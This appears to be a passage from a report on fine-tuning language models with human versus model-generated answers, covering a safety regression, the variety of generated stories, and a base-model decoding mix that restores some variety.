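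Training on human answers can also make a model less safe. The smaller Llama gave seriously harmful answers to 47% of harmful requests after training on Dolly's human answers, up from about 1% before, compared with 4% after training on its own answers. Schaffelder and Gatt did not test mixtures, so it is unclear how many human answers a developer could keep before safety suffered. Using human answers mainly for prompts on which people have good reason to disagree would limit how many the model trains on, but this is also untested.

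The third option is to exempt creative tasks, as ReAlign did with stories and poems. This is sensible given the results on fiction, where a generator's gain in consistency is worth least. But ReAlign's developers never measured whether the exemption kept their model's stories varied. All the other answers are still in the generator's style, and a model could carry that style over into its stories.

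*CreativeInstruct* (2026) reports that model-generated training data designed for creativity made a Llama model's stories more varied in meaning and narrative. General instruction prompts worked better than story prompts when the training sets were the same size. In *Scaling Creative Writing Beyond Story-Centric Data with Attribute-Guided Genre Expansion* (2026), a model's output became steadily more varied as its fine-tuning data covered more genres, up to 13. Both results suggest that developers should consider the range of the whole training set as well as whether people or a model wrote the stories. Neither result shows that generated stories are as varied as human ones.

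A developer can also recover some variety after training. Peeperkorn and colleagues combined the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities with the base model's, choosing each token according to

γ log p_tuned + (1 − γ) log p_base

with γ = 0.5, and only among tokens that the fine-tuned model already considered reasonably likely. Stories became more varied for four of the five models without a loss of measured quality, but the gains were modest. The method requires running two models at once. It can also restore only what the base model would have written, so a view or an idea that existed only in the discarded human answers does not come back.
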